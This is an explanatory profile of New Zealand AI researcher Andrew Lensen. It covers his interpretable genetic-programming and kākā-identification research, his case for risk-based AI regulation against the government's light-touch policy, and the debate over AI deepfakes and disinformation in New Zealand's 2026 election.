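# Andrew Lensen on AI risk and regulation in New Zealand

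## Who Andrew Lensen is and what he researches

Andrew Lensen is a New Zealand computer scientist and a senior lecturer in artificial intelligence at Te Herenga Waka—Victoria University of Wellington. He works on explainable AI, the methods that let people see how an AI system reaches its outputs. He also often comments on AI in the New Zealand media, where he argues for a national body to oversee AI and for binding, risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. New Zealand governments have so far preferred to rely on existing law.

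Lensen has spent his academic career at Victoria University of Wellington. His university profile lists a bachelor's degree (2015), first-class honours (2016) and a doctorate in computer science (2019), followed by a postdoctoral fellowship, a lectureship from July 2020 and a senior lectureship from January 2023. He has directed the university's AI programme since October 2024. He also leads RAISE, a responsible-AI research initiative whose *Our Team* page lists founding members from six New Zealand universities and from industry.

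Since January 2025 Lensen has been a director of LensenMcGavin AI, a consultancy that specialises in responsible AI. He declares this commercial interest on his university profile. The stricter AI rules he argues for would probably bring the firm more work. Chris McGavin, also of the firm, is an industry partner in RAISE.

Most of Lensen's research funding is public. The grants that Victoria University of Wellington lists for him include two from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, one for recognising individual parrots (2024 to 2028) and one for finding weaknesses in software supply chains (2025 to 2029). The Royal Society of New Zealand is funding work on explainable AI in cancer care until 2028. Callaghan Innovation, a government agency, paid for earlier projects on fish and irrigated land. He has also received industry money, through a 2024 grant from the technology industry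 association NZTech to survey and report for the AI Forum, an industry body.

### Formulas that a person can read

A deep neural network turns an input into an answer through many layers of connected nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, puts the total through a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the answers are right, but it doesn't give any single weight a meaning that a person could name. Lensen calls such a network a "black box". He said in *Putting AI to use in Aotearoa* (2025), by the public broadcaster RNZ, that even an expert finds it very hard to "look at those numbers and figure out what it's doing".

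Researchers can probe such a network for clues, or they can use a simpler model. In his technical papers, Lensen mostly uses simpler models that are interpretable, meaning a person can read them directly. He builds them with genetic programming, which starts with a large batch of random formulas and scores each one on the task. It then makes the next batch from the high scorers by swapping a piece of one formula for a piece of another (crossover) or replacing a piece at random (mutation), and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations.

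He applies this to data with many variables per item, aiming to reduce them to a few numbers while keeping similar items close together. Computer scientists call this dimensionality reduction, or manifold learning when the patterns in the data are curved. A popular method, t-SNE, moves points around a plot until similar ones are next to each other. It produces a good picture but no formula, so people can't tell from the picture which variables determined a point's position.

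Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2019), in *Can Genetic Programming Do Manifold Learning Too?*, proposed evolving the missing formula. Each candidate is a set of small trees, one for every output number. The leaves of a tree are the original variables and some constants, and the branches join them by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values and so on. The score rewards a candidate for keeping each item's neighbours in order:

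Fitness = (1/n²) × Σ_I Σ_a Agreement(|Pos(a, N_I) − Pos(a, N′_I)|)

n is the number of items, N_I is the list of item I's neighbours from nearest to farthest in the original data, and N′_I is the same list after compression. Pos gives neighbour a's place in a list. Agreement is 1 if the neighbour has kept its place and falls towards 0 the further it has moved.

This invented example of the steps is far smaller than anything in the papers. Three wines each have three measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, and the task is to find one number per wine that preserves which wines are nearest neighbours.

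| Wine | Alcohol | Colour | Acidity | Alcohol + acidity | Alcohol + colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A and B are each other's nearest neighbour over all three measurements, and C is nearer to B than to A. Suppose the first random formula is just "acidity". It puts A beside C and gives all three wines the wrong nearest neighbour. "Alcohol + acidity" gives A and B the right one but still places C nearer to A. A mutation then replaces acidity with colour. "Alcohol + colour" gives all three wines the right nearest neighbour, so it survives. It is also easy for a person to read, since wines high on the scale are strong and dark, and acidity doesn't affect the score.

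Real evolved formulas can be almost this short. Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation*, ran a later version on records of 358 skin-disease patients, each with 34 variables. One pair of formulas used seven of the variables and still roughly separated three of the six diagnoses. The formula for horizontal position subtracted a variable for the thinning of one layer of skin, which put the psoriasis patients on the left of the plot. Medical textbooks associate that thinning with psoriasis, so a clinician could check the model against what doctors already know.

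Lensen and his co-authors acknowledge that making the formulas readable has drawbacks. In their 2019 tests, they compressed ten datasets, trained a standard classifier on the results and counted how often it named the right class. With only two output numbers, t-SNE beat the evolved formulas on eight of the ten datasets. On COIL20, a set of photographs of 20 objects, t-SNE scored 94.8% and the formulas 62.8%. With five output numbers, the evolved formulas won on six of the ten. The 2020 version took 30 hours on its largest dataset, while t-SNE took about two minutes. Its formulas also became unreadable once they grew past roughly 100 parts, and Lensen and his colleagues conceded that they were then on the way to becoming as much of a black box as t-SNE.

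*Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning* (Cravens, Lensen and colleagues, 2024) therefore penalises complexity. If two branches of a tree have complexities L and R, adding them gives a complexity of L + R, multiplying them gives about L × R, and using a harder function such as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) gives 2 to the power of L + R. The method also penalises lopsided and very large trees. The program evolves a range of solutions, from crude and simple to accurate and elaborate, and the user chooses among them.

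They compared this method with an older one of Lensen's that did not penalise complicated trees, on seven datasets with between 13 and 1,024 variables. The benchmark was a random forest, a common classifier, using all the original variables. On the three easiest datasets, the new method reached the benchmark with much smaller trees. On a set of handwritten digits, it came within one percentage point, using about 100 tree nodes compared with the older method's 500. On COIL20, a typical result scored 94.2% compared with the older method's 99.1%, but its largest tree had seven nodes instead of 31. The new method failed on Isolet, a set of recordings of spoken letters, where it stayed about 10% below the benchmark and the older method needed some 1,000 nodes to reach it. Cravens and colleagues put the usual loss on harder datasets at under 5%.

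The 2024 experiment did not test whether people understand these models better. It used small tree size as a proxy for understanding and left trials with users to future work. The COIL20 result still consists of 20 trees, and its variables are the brightness values of single pixels, which mean little to anyone. *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes having a chatbot explain the formula to the user, but the explanation then comes from a model nobody can read. None of these experiments involves interpreting a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

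### Parrots, floods and public-sector algorithms

Lensen is less strict about readability in his applied projects. In *Re-Identifying Kākā with AI-Automated Video Key Frame Extraction*, Maddigan, Lensen and Shaw (2025) describe a system they built to tell individual kākā apart on video. Kākā are threatened forest parrots, and ecologists usually track them by fitting leg bands, which is slow and means handling the birds. The footage came from a camera inside a feeder at Zealandia, a fenced sanctuary in Wellington.

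The system first finds the bird in each frame and throws out the blurriest fifth. It groups the rest into clusters of similar images and keeps one image from each. A neural network turns each kept image into a list of numbers, which the system uses to find the closest match among images from other videos. The system then identifies the bird by a vote across these matches. With the best methods, the vote was right in 98% to 99% of videos in all three datasets.

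The clustering, however, did not measurably improve on picking seven frames at random. The conditions were also favourable, with good light, birds posed in profile, and every bird in the main test already in the database. In a harder trial on the smallest dataset, using frames from an earlier selection method, the share of single images with a correct match fell from 93.8% to 69.9% when the pool also held images of birds without bands. Maddigan and colleagues expect lower accuracy once they add footage from trail cameras. They declare the business ministry's grant in the paper.

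Victoria University of Wellington lists theses under Lensen's supervision on flood forecasting, the vocal dialects of kākā, the policy and practice of AI security, and better safety tools for public-sector algorithms. His profile also mentions collaborations on legal decision-making. A university grant that began in February 2026 supports a study of how stress affects the way people interact with large language models, and how that affects political polarisation.

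### Public work and the 2026 award

The biographical note in Lensen's 2020 paper mentions only technical interests. The note in *Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning* (2021) adds explainable AI and AI ethics. The 2024 paper, citing the European Union's data protection law, warns that opaque methods can have serious ethical and legal consequences in regulated sectors.

Speaking to RNZ in October 2025, Lensen described a trade-off between models that perform very well and ones "that we can sort of trust". He said the worst thing a computer scientist can do is hand people a tool and tell them to "just trust it", and he attributed the public's distrust of AI partly to a lack of understanding of how it works. He also backed regulation as a way to get the benefits of AI while limiting its harms, and mentioned an open letter on the subject that he and other experts had sent to party leaders.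 He did not argue in that piece that the law should require interpretable models.

Much of his public comment concerns systems quite unlike the ones he evolves, such as generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Generative AI can make deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that show a person doing or saying something they did not. He told RNZ that the worries that keep him awake at night include deepfakes, bias in automated decisions and the effect of American-made AI on New Zealand culture.

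Lensen gives interviews to RNZ, the *New Zealand Herald* and the news site Stuff, and writes articles, including for The Conversation, which publishes work by academics for general readers. In April 2026, Lensen, Plaut and colleagues published an article there, *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, about New Zealanders' growing use of AI and their growing unease about it.

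Lensen also comments regularly through the Science Media Centre, which collects researchers' comments on news stories and passes them to journalists. The Centre's *artificial intelligence* page describes it as independent and funded by the same business ministry that pays for the kākā project. Under the Centre's *AI Disclosure Policy for Experts*, contributors may use AI to polish their wording if they disclose it, but are expected to do their own thinking. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) gathered comments for the Centre from Lensen and others that September, after the heads of AI companies had called for international cooperation to slow development.

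In March 2026 this work won him a Critic and Conscience of Society Award. The philanthropic Gama Foundation sponsors the annual prize, which rewards academics for acting as critic and conscience of society, a role New Zealand's Education and Training Act 2020 gives them. Universities New Zealand's *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship* (2026) credits Lensen with questioning the rush to adopt AI tools and pressing for transparent decisions and ethical standards. Rod McNaughton, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Auckland, won the other award that year.

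Lensen placed himself between people who see AI as a bubble about to burst and people who see it as an unstoppable route to dystopia. "The reality is almost always found in the middle," he said. He also said he tries to hold big technology companies and the government to account for the harm AI tools can do. Universities New Zealand reports that several politicians have said his research and commentary informed their thinking on AI policy, but it does not name them.

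## Whether New Zealand needs its own AI law

New Zealand has no law written specifically for AI. In June 2024 the coalition government led by the centre-right National Party decided that it would rather rely on existing laws and guidance than pass new AI legislation. It calls this a light-touch approach. Lensen has argued against the policy from the start.

### The government's case

Judith Collins, then the science and technology minister, set out the policy in a Cabinet paper, *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) released in July 2024. Collins was worried that New Zealand businesses were slow to take up AI, partly because they didn't know what rules were coming. In a 2021 survey she cited, only 28% of businesses agreed that they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications.

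She responded by promising that the rules would mostly stay the same. Privacy, consumer protection and human rights law is largely "technology-neutral", meaning it applies to what an organisation does, whatever tools it uses. AI also has so many uses that a law aimed at "speculated harms" might restrict harmless ones and hurt productivity. The government would therefore intervene only to enable innovation or deal with acute risks. Even then, it would prefer to adapt existing law, or to use voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audits, before considering a standalone AI Act.

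In July 2025 Shane Reti, the next science minister, turned this into a national strategy, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence*. Until then New Zealand was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without an AI strategy. Reti wanted the country to become good at using AI that others build, since building the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, 67% of larger firms used some form of AI, up from 48% a year earlier. But 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in it. In Australia, 38% of such firms said they did not plan to adopt it.

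Reti's headline claim was that generative AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP. The strategy credits this figure to Microsoft, while his Cabinet paper, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), credits it to Accenture and Microsoft and gives it as "up to $75 billion". Microsoft sells generative AI and Accenture, a consultancy, helps companies install it, so both gain if businesses believe the forecast.

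The forecast also has little bearing on whether to regulate. It estimates what adopting AI could bring, and neither of Reti's documents compares the gain under a light-touch approach with the gain under binding rules. Reti wasn't proposing any regulatory change, so he didn't have to supply the impact analysis that normally comes with such a proposal.

A better reason for caution is the country's size. The office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor (PMCSA, 2024) pointed out that New Zealand lacks the market power to make foreign suppliers follow onerous rules that don't apply elsewhere. If it wants their products, it may have to match other countries' rules. The office added that New Zealand might benefit from products that companies design for countries with stricter rules.

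### Lensen's objections and the open letter

Lensen responded to Collins's paper in a 2024 column for the *New Zealand Herald*. According to the fact box printed with the column, the Privacy Commissioner had noted that he could issue only token fines compared with his counterparts in Australia and elsewhere, which counts against relying on existing law.

When the strategy came out a year later, Lensen called for "clear legislation and well-resourced enforcement mechanisms" in comments for the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*. Others viewed the strategy more favourably. Adrian Clark, an associate professor at the University of Canterbury, thought the focus on adoption was sensible but wanted more detail on ethics and the replacement of workers.

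Lensen explained his reasons more fully that month in *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, an article for The Conversation. He agreed with Reti that New Zealand can't afford to build its own large generative models and should build services on models made by others. But he saw few barriers for the government to remove, and no new money to help companies. He found useful material on detecting bias and on human oversight in the 42-page business guidance released with the strategy, but the guidance is voluntary.

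He also objected that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown that is New Zealand's founding document. Developers overseas train most AI systems on other populations, so a health AI system bought from the United States, for example, might work less well for Māori patients. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in AI governance, disagreed. Taiuru counted tens of references to Māori, Māori data and Māori custom in the strategy documents, considered them equivalent to the Treaty's principles, and noted that other legal instruments protect Māori rights.

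On 1 September 2025 Lensen, Chris McGavin and Cassandra Mudgway, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Canterbury, published an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins. More than 20 AI experts signed it, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. They cited low public trust, AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented, and decision-making systems that discriminate. They wrote that "any powerful technology needs good governance, and AI is no exception," and did not present themselves as opponents of AI.

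They demanded that the main parties work together on risk-based regulation and that New Zealand have a national AI oversight body. Both demands also appear on the form for supporters, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*. The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI* lists academics, businesspeople and members of AI start-ups among the signatories, along with the Green Party's co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson. By February 2026 more than 800 members of the public had also signed.

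Several of the experts explained their views in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*. Lensen declared his interest in LensenMcGavin AI, but McGavin, who commented as a director of the same firm, declared no conflict of interest.

### The European model

Lensen and McGavin both point to the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Lensen calls this risk-based law a good starting point, but he thinks New Zealand could manage with something much simpler.

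The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers. An invented supermarket chain could have tools in every one of them:

| Tier | The supermarket's tool | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A score of shoppers' behaviour in the rest of their lives, used to refuse them entry | The Act bans it |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk assessment, human oversight, record-keeping |
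| Limited risk | A chatbot for customers | Customers must know they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spell checker | Almost nothing |

Most uses of AI fall into the bottom two tiers. Lensen therefore argues that a law like this wouldn't reduce New Zealand's productivity much unless companies were doing something risky, in which case slowing down might be worth it.

In July 2025 Lensen praised the EU for resisting lobbying to delay its AI Act. The EU has since delayed the part that matters most to his argument, the duties for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act still has its risk tiers, but nobody can yet show from experience what the high-risk duties cost companies or how much harm they prevent. New Zealand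 could copy the design now or wait to see how it works.

### Whether existing law covers the harms

Lensen's article raises the prospect of companies using AI to deny people jobs, bank loans or entry to supermarkets. Existing law covers part of this. The Human Rights Act 1993 forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race or sex, whether a manager or a computer program makes the decision.

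Discrimination by AI software is hard to detect. Suppose a bank's software turns down Māori applicants more often than others with the same income, because it has learned to mark down people from certain suburbs. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so only someone with access to all the decisions could see the pattern, and with a black-box model even they might not find the cause. A law that relies on complaints will miss most cases like this. The European high-risk duties would make the bank look for the pattern before it used the software. This is the best argument for new rules, but it only supports a duty to check, which Parliament could add to an existing law.

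Fraud, another harm on Lensen's list, is different because it is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. If a cloned voice persuades a customer to transfer their savings, the hard question is whether the customer or the bank should bear the loss. Banking rules could settle that, but risk tiers for AI systems don't.

In other areas, existing law has a clear gap. Mudgway's example is the offence of making an intimate visual recording, which depends on the victim being somewhere they could reasonably expect privacy. A sexual deepfake shows a scene that never happened, so there is no such place.

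The Privacy Commissioner partly agrees with each side. In 2024 he supported the view that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law. He still thought so in June 2025, in a comment included in MBIE's *Going for Growth*, but he also wrote of "known regulatory gaps" that put the country behind its peers, and he recommended updating the Privacy Act. The government had declared existing law good enough, but he had yet to see any analysis of where existing regulation works well and where gaps in it worry the public.

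### Whether rules slow adoption or build trust

Both sides think uncertainty discourages businesses from using AI. Reti's remedy is to promise stable, permissive policy. McGavin argues that the lack of clear rules has probably stifled more innovation than it has encouraged. Olivia Erdelyi, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury who signed the letter, also blames legal uncertainty for low adoption.

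Some of the government's own evidence supports the letter. In MBIE's 2024 paper, Collins reported that 78% of New Zealand respondents to a survey of small businesses were concerned that AI was outpacing regulation, and that over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned about AI being malicious, unregulated or harmful in unintended ways. She listed this mistrust as an obstacle to the spread of AI. In a later survey of 47 countries, four out of five New Zealanders did not think current regulation was adequate.

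These surveys show that people want more rules, but not that more rules would lead firms to use more AI. Among firms not using AI in 2024, 43% gave lack of expertise as the main reason, which an AI Act wouldn't fix. Small firms in Australia are ahead of those in New Zealand, but that gap isn't evidence for or against an AI law, because neither country had one. Australia's mandatory guardrails were still only a proposal when McGavin recommended them as a model in September 2025.

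MBIE's strategy cites an analysis from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for the claim that countries with clear strategies and supportive policies do better than those with "fragmented or restrictive approaches". That claim would count against scattered rules as well as heavy ones. In an April 2026 article, Lensen and his co-authors described New Zealand's current position as a "patchwork of existing rules".

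Many New Zealanders use AI without trusting it much. Lensen and colleagues reported in the same article that nearly eight in ten had used AI tools in the past year and more than half were using them at least weekly. These figures weaken any claim that the public must trust AI before it will use it, although using a chatbot privately is different from rebuilding a business around AI. Lensen's case for regulation is stronger when it rests on preventing harm than on promoting uptake.

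The risk that strict rules would drive companies away is also hard to assess. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland and another signatory, warned that companies may leave strict countries for permissive ones, much as they move to places with low taxes. In June 2025 Reti promised that New Zealand's rules would be no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries, but he did not name those countries. Many OECD members are in the EU and subject to its AI Act, so his promise might still allow fairly strict rules.

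### An AI Act, amended laws or a coordinating body

The people who signed the letter do not all want the same kind of regulation. McGavin would accept either a standalone AI Act or a revision of existing law, provided it isn't copied from another country and gives proper weight to the Treaty and to Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources. Michael Daubs, a media lecturer at the University of Otago and a former policy analyst in the government's digital policy team, wants binding, statutory rules, ideally with a central agency to coordinate them. Erdelyi would look to international technical standards as well as to the EU.

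Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Lensen's university, fully supports the oversight body but sees no need for a New Zealand AI Act that tries to govern how multinational companies develop their systems. Knott thinks coalitions of countries should do that, and has worked on such efforts through the Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD. A New Zealand body would represent the country in international talks on AI safety, some of which New Zealand misses because it has no AI safety institute. It would also help Parliament notice when a bill on another subject has become a bill about AI.

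Knott's example was the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would make search engines negotiate with New Zealand news providers over the use of their work. Google had begun putting AI summaries at the top of its search results. The summaries draw on news stories and keep readers from clicking through to the publishers' sites. The bill therefore matters far more now than it did when its drafters were thinking of links. Knott believed neither side of Parliament had fully recognised this.

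Knott and Lensen may disagree less than they appear to. Knott objects to a New Zealand law on how companies *develop* AI. The tiers Lensen recommends mostly concern how people *use* it, and Knott agrees that New Zealand should legislate on that. They still differ on whether the rules belong in one new law or in many existing ones. PMCSA noted gaps in current law, including the lack of any New Zealand law on lethal autonomous weapons, but found no universal support worldwide for urgently creating new AI law. It thought closing the gaps in privacy and data protection would have benefits beyond AI.

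The body therefore has the broadest support among the letter's signatories, but it is also the vaguer of the two demands. It could be an office that coordinates ministries or something much larger, such as a regulator that can inspect a company's software and fine the company. Lensen's call for well-resourced enforcement suggests he wants something closer to the regulator.

### Party policies and the 2026 election

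The government did not change course after the letter. In November 2025, Lensen said in The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* that many politicians don't understand AI or its risks. He feared they would regulate it only after a dreadful case, such as child sexual abuse or mass fraud. By August 2026, he was calling regulation "almost a reputational thing" in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?*, because New Zealand's trading partners all had some version of it. Those versions vary widely, since a year earlier he had grouped two of the partners, Japan and Singapore, with New Zealand as the most relaxed countries.

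Calls for an AI oversight body in New Zealand grew in July after the Australian government announced a national agency to coordinate AI policy and regulation. Tukaki (2026) described the resulting debate in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*.

Labour, the main opposition party, took up the idea on 9 September. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), it promised an Office of AI with a senior minister accountable for the work, and it attacked National for leaving too many decisions to big technology companies. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that the plan also includes an online safety regulator and payment for creators. Labour also promised that a person would remain accountable for any government decision affecting someone's access to a service. The plan is close to Knott's proposal for a coordinating office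 alongside specific rules. Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say how much it would cost.

*AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), by the AI-powered news site News Wire, describes how the other parties responded. The Greens, whose leaders had signed the letter, went furthest, proposing an AI office that would grow into an independent commission, audits of high-risk algorithms, public registers of the AI systems that government agencies use, and a right to challenge or opt out of AI-assisted decisions.

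National kept its 2025 strategy. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, called it "proportionate to the risks that are there", warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios" and opposed a separate AI office or safety agency. A year earlier, Lensen had rejected the idea that the risks were hypothetical, saying that AI harm was already occurring and that people asked him about new cases nearly every day. David Seymour, the leader of National's coalition partner ACT, questioned the need for Labour's online safety regulator because the Department of Internal Affairs already had one, but he wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas so that New Zealand could follow quickly. His party's main contribution to AI law was a member's bill on deepfakes.

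The election on 7 November did not settle the question. Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026) reports that, in the final count, National, ACT and New Zealand First together won 65 of the 130 seats, and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reports that Luxon stayed on as caretaker prime minister and opened talks with Opportunity, which he had repeatedly ruled out working with during the campaign.

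New Zealand still had no new government, and so no new government policy on AI, when Chapman (2026) reviewed the parties' positions on 1 December in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government unlikely before the new year. National would enter government opposed to an AI office. None of the five demands that the Opportunity Party calls non-negotiable is about AI; they cover prices, political reform, health, the oceans and the climate.

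## Deepfakes, elections and everyday use of AI

In March 2026, ahead of that year's election, Lensen and Andrew Geddis, a professor of law at the University of Otago, also made a narrower argument, that New Zealand's electoral law wasn't ready for generative AI. *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ's rules aren't ready* (Lensen and Geddis, 2026) warned that almost anyone could now produce a smear campaign at virtually no cost, when this once needed a professional illustrator. Even if the parties held back, lobby groups or people overseas might not.

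### Fake news pages

One of their examples was a landslide that killed six people at a beach campsite in Mount Maunganui in January 2026. Fake pictures of it spread widely. AAP FactCheck's *Facebook pages peddle AI images of NZ landslide disaster* found that the pictures contained impossible geography and invented details, and were not labelled as AI-generated.

Some came from NZ News Hub, a Facebook page with almost the same name as Newshub, a real news outlet that closed in 2024. 1News' *AI-generated 'news' pages on social media misleading thousands of Kiwis* (2026) examined 209 of the page's posts from January and found no AI label on any image. The page had added crushed houses and cars to images of the landslide and animated a photo of a teenage victim so that she appeared to dance. RNZ's *How fake NZ news pages are swamping Facebook with AI slop* (2026) describes another of the page's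 posts, a fake video of Luxon at Waitangi on the national holiday in February.

Lensen explained to 1News how pages like NZ News Hub work. A script monitors real news sites and sends their stories to a large language model with instructions to rewrite them. An image or video generator then illustrates the text, sometimes starting from the real photo, and the script posts the result. He said the process was "nearly always fully automated". NZ News Hub's posts sometimes still contained the model's closing remarks, such as an offer to make the story more dramatic.

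He told RNZ that the people running these pages want reactions, comments and shares, which build a following and may bring in advertising money. If he is right, they feature politicians to attract clicks and may not care who wins.

Lensen worried that the pages would make people trust real news less. Only 32% of New Zealanders trusted the news in the latest survey by Auckland University of Technology (AUT). 1News found some support for this worry in the comments under NZ News Hub's posts, where many people blamed "the media" for the fake pictures. Lensen advised established outlets to be very cautious about using AI. Merja Myllylahti, who studies journalism at AUT, thought they could gain trust by telling audiences exactly how they use AI, for instance to transcribe interviews.

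### What electoral law allowed in March 2026

New Zealand law defines an election advertisement as any message that directly or indirectly promotes or opposes a party or candidate. Lensen and Geddis explained that each advertisement must name the person responsible for it. Spending limits apply in the three months before election day, and anyone who promotes a party or candidate by name needs that party's or candidate's written permission.

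The law put far fewer limits on what an advertisement could claim. It didn't require anyone to disclose the use of AI, and it had no general ban on misleading or even false advertisements. It was an offence to publish a statement you knew was false in order to influence votes, but only in the last three days before voting closed. Voting now takes 12 days. A week before election day, when people are already voting, someone could publish a fake video of a party leader confessing to a crime without committing this offence, even if they knew the video was false and wanted to change the result.

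A ban on "undue influence" over voters might also cover some deepfakes, because it prohibits using fraud to stop people voting freely. A fake message that polling places had closed could count as such fraud. But the law dates from the 19th century, and nobody has used it for many years.

Lensen and Geddis proposed requiring election advertisements to disclose the use of AI and extending the ban on deliberate lies to the whole voting period. They also pointed to laws on campaign deepfakes in the European Union and many American states, and to the Australian Electoral Commission's register of disinformation. The register corrects false claims about how voting works but, as they acknowledged, doesn't cover claims about parties or candidates.

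Disclosure was already a popular idea. Heather Claycomb, who chaired the Public Relations Institute of New Zealand, supported it in the NZ Herald, asking "Why would you not want to disclose that?" Isaacs (2025), in *Playing politics with AI*, called it the minimum New Zealand needed. One of her examples was an ACT post on Instagram about interest rate cuts, illustrated with an AI-generated image of a Māori couple from a stock photo library. National's attack advertisements in 2023 also used AI-generated people. A duty to disclose would cover pictures like these, but a ban on deepfakes of real people, such as the one South Korea imposes on political advertising for 90 days before an election, would not, because the people pictured don't exist.

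### AI in the 2026 campaign

In February every party that 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026) asked agreed that nobody should use AI to deceive voters. They differed on how they would use it themselves:

| Party | Stated position in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| National | Uses some AI-generated content on social media and tries to label it |
| Labour | Doesn't use AI to make images or videos |
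| ACT | Uses AI for drafting and research, with staff checking; as a rule, no false images of real people |
| Greens | No plans to use generative AI for campaign material |
| New Zealand First | Labelled AI memes and images, but no AI-written scripts, slogans or strategy |
| Te Pāti Māori | Any use must be open and follow Māori custom |

Te Pāti Māori, a party that campaigns for Māori rights, said its MPs were already constant targets of fake images and articles meant to stir up anti-Māori feeling.

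National had by then published a set of AI images about its opponents. The caption began "LEAKED! We asked AI to show us what it knows about Labour/Greens/TPM" (TPM is Te Pāti Māori). It appears in *Official Information Act request relating to AI image guidelines* (2026), a reply from the Prime Minister's department (DPMC) to a request for the prompts behind the images. Lensen and Geddis mention criticism of National for AI cartoons of opposition leaders. But a disclosure rule would have made little difference to this post, because the caption already told readers that the party had used AI.

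Foreign pages made cruder fakes. Elmas (2026), in *Disinformation operation targets Chris Hipkins ahead of election*, traced a series of false stories about the Labour leader to a Facebook page with a Turkish name, run from Vietnam and Canada. The page claimed that he was suing the public broadcaster TVNZ for $250 million, that his fiancée had just had twins and, on 22 August, that he had died. Several of the pictures were AI-generated. Some posts had thousands of views, and at least one linked to a spam website, which fits Lensen's view that the people behind such pages want to make money. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign-linked disinformation page targets NZ politics* found similar false stories about Luxon on another page. One of these stories drew hundreds of comments, mostly from people who seemed to believe it.

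AI advertising was also prominent enough that RNZ reported on its effects. The Otago Daily Times carried the report as *The impact of AI ads on the election campaign* (2026). Lensen had made his main comments on AI and the election months earlier, in February and March.

Public bodies mostly responded with advice. In July the Electoral Commission asked people to check information about enrolling and voting before sharing it, as Waatea News' *Think Before You Share* (2026) reports. Complaints about election material could go to several bodies, and the Broadcasting Standards Authority's guide *Submit an Election Programme Complaint* directs people to a chart showing which body handles which complaints.

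One of those bodies, the advertising industry's Advertising Standards Authority, judges whether political advertisements mislead. Dexter (2026) reports in *Complaint partly upheld against 'misleading' National attack ad* that the authority told National in September not to reuse the current version of a flyer about Labour's capital gains tax. So political advertisers face some check on misleading claims even without a general ban in law. But the complainant had received the flyer in July, and a ruling that slow would be little use against a deepfake published during voting.

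The changes that Lensen and Geddis discussed would have caught few of these cases. The last row of this table is an invented case of the kind they would catch:

| Case | Duty to disclose AI | Ban on lies throughout voting | Register of false claims about voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT's stock image of a Māori couple | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| National's "LEAKED!" images | Caption already mentions AI | Published too early | Doesn't apply |
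| False report of Hipkins's death | Hard to enforce overseas | Published too early | Doesn't apply |
| Fake video, a week before election day, announcing that polling places have closed | Applies | Applies | Applies |

### The case against new rules on political speech

Some people object that officials shouldn't police political argument at all. The chair of the Advertising Standards Authority took roughly this view when dismissing a complaint about an advertisement supporting ACT. According to Scoop's *Advocacy Ad For ACT Party Didn’t Breach Code*, the chair didn't want a "technical or unduly strict interpretation" of the rules to hinder open debate.

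This is a better argument against a longer ban on lies than against a disclosure rule. To enforce the ban, someone has to decide whether a claim is false and whether the publisher knew it, perhaps while people are voting. A disclosure rule only requires them to find out how the advertisement was made.

Lensen and Geddis themselves cite research suggesting that an AI-generated image makes people more likely to believe someone is guilty of a crime, even when they know the image is fake. If political images work the same way, a disclosure label would tell voters that an image is fake but would not undo its effect on what they believe.

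There is also little evidence so far that AI-made material changes votes. Lensen and Geddis warned that candidates could profile voters and automatically send each one a message about their biggest concerns. But *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (Jensen, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with 8,587 participants in which tailored political messages were not significantly more persuasive than one message for everybody. The experiment tested tailoring, so it can't show whether a convincing fake video would persuade voters. Many candidates in the United States used AI in advertisements for the 2026 midterms, but *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) found it unclear whether the advertisements would bring out voters.

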